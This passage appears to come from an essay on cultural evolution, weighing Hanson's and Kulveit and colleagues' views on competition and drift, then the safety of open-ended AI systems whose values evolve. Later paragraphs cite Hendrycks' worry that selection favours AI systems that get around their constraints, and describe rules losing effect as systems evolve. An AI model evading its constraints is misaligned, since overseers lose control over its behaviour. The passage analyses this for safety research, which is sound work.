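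Hanson thinks the main selection pressure left is that some cultures have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. Suppose 99 per cent of people belong to a culture with 1.5 children per woman and 1 per cent to a culture with 3, and all children keep their parents' culture. The smaller culture then doubles relative to the larger one in every generation and catches up after between six and seven generations, or about 200 years.

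In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers people who don't mind behaving maladaptively as long as they achieve their other goals. He argues that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants needs those descendants to survive. He sees two ways out, both of which would be very hard and require great sacrifices. One is to change the conditions of cultural evolution so that natural selection again produces adaptive cultures. The other is a change large enough to amount to an "end of culture", after which something other than simple natural selection would largely drive culture.

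Ending competition among AI systems and people would be a step towards the second. If Hanson is right, this would make matters worse unless something replaced selection, because what little selection pressure is left would be gone.

But "maladaptive" covers two failures. A culture may lose ground to others that spread faster, or it may be unable to sustain itself even without rivals. If a global authority really ended competition, cultures could no longer be eliminated by rivals, but a society that stopped having children or maintaining its power stations could still die out. Something like a minimal criterion could guard against that without ranking cultures against one another. Authorities could also restrain harmful change by direct enforcement, which does not require competition.

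A commenter on Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether drift might be good, and doubts that we would be better off if our culture had stayed as it was in 1500. People from that time would have considered votes for women horrifically maladaptive, and our descendants in 2500 may judge us as severely as we judge slavery and the Inquisition. Some apparent decay may also be people giving up norms that a richer and safer society no longer needs.

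The comment is a good objection to the assumption that change away from old norms is a loss. It does not refute Hanson's claim about survival, because a change can be morally good and still lead to a smaller population. It also relies on hindsight. People today approve of the changes since 1500 partly because those changes shaped their standards, and people in any drifting culture could approve of its past changes for the same reason.

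Hanson himself gives an example of how much a culture's worth and its adaptiveness can differ. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that he deeply loves his culture's songs, stories and festivals but has come to see the culture as broken, so he evidently loves it for something other than its success at persisting.

Kulveit and colleagues share part of Hanson's premise, although they worry about too much competition. They write that cultural evolution is not directed at human thriving, and that harmful ideas often spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses. They call competition between groups an imperfect guardrail against this damage, because communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail and the ideas disappeared with them. Ending all such competition would remove this guardrail along with the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

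Competition between cultures protected people only because culture needed human hosts, so keeping that competition would not preserve the protection. Once AI systems can create, select and pass on ideas, an ideology that ruins its human followers can survive without them, and groups that serve AI systems well may do better than groups that serve people. Hanson's first remedy, stronger selection between cultures, would then no longer favour cultures that are good for people.

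That leaves deliberate guidance. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture, unlike natural evolution, is reflective, so people can steer it through education, criticism and promoting particular values. They also argue that AI could speed up cultural change so much that societies would have no time to learn which new ideas are dangerous. Ending competition might slow the change and make guidance easier. The artificial life experiments offer no evidence on this, because none contained individuals that could reflect on where the population was going.

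### Control over open-ended AI

Artificial life researchers Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss searches that never stop innovating and might design new neural networks, new learning algorithms or even artificial general intelligence. They argue that such searches have their own safety problems, chiefly whether people can control the searches' creativity productively and predictably. They aim to start research on these problems and expect the study of open-ended evolution to contribute to it.

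*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes open-ended AI as trading control for creativity. Most alignment work assumes that an AI system optimises an objective people have written down. An open-ended system has no such fixed objective. Its values emerge from interactions among agents, models, tools and changing environments, and they can evolve throughout its lifetime. Rules that worked early on may stop working, so people have to keep updating them.

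The melody program can illustrate how a rule loses its effect. Suppose its designers dislike monotony, so they forbid playing any note more than twice in a row. If the melodies later evolve notes of different lengths, a melody can hold one note for most of its duration and still pass. The same rule then no longer prevents monotony, even though no melody has broken it.

Hendrycks fears that selection will favour systems that get around their constraints. This problem remains when competition ends, because an open-ended system can produce behaviour that its constraints do not cover, even when that behaviour brings no reproductive advantage, if nobody foresaw it. Novelty search makes this more likely because it rewards behaviour that earlier individuals have not shown.

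*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* is more favourable to open-ended systems, but it treats solving their safety problems as a minimum requirement for building one. It recommends working on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safety solution may depend on the system's design. Researchers could follow this advice and still wait to deploy such systems until they are safe, but it leaves open how they could tell in advance that a system will remain safe after its values change.

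Developers therefore face the choice between drift and lock-in within each system they build. Fixing an AI system's values permanently prevents drift but risks entrenching the developers' mistakes if the system gains lasting power. If developers let the values evolve, they can't guarantee what those values will become. Guidance that people keep updating would avoid both extremes, but only while people have enough influence to update it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that influence gradually.
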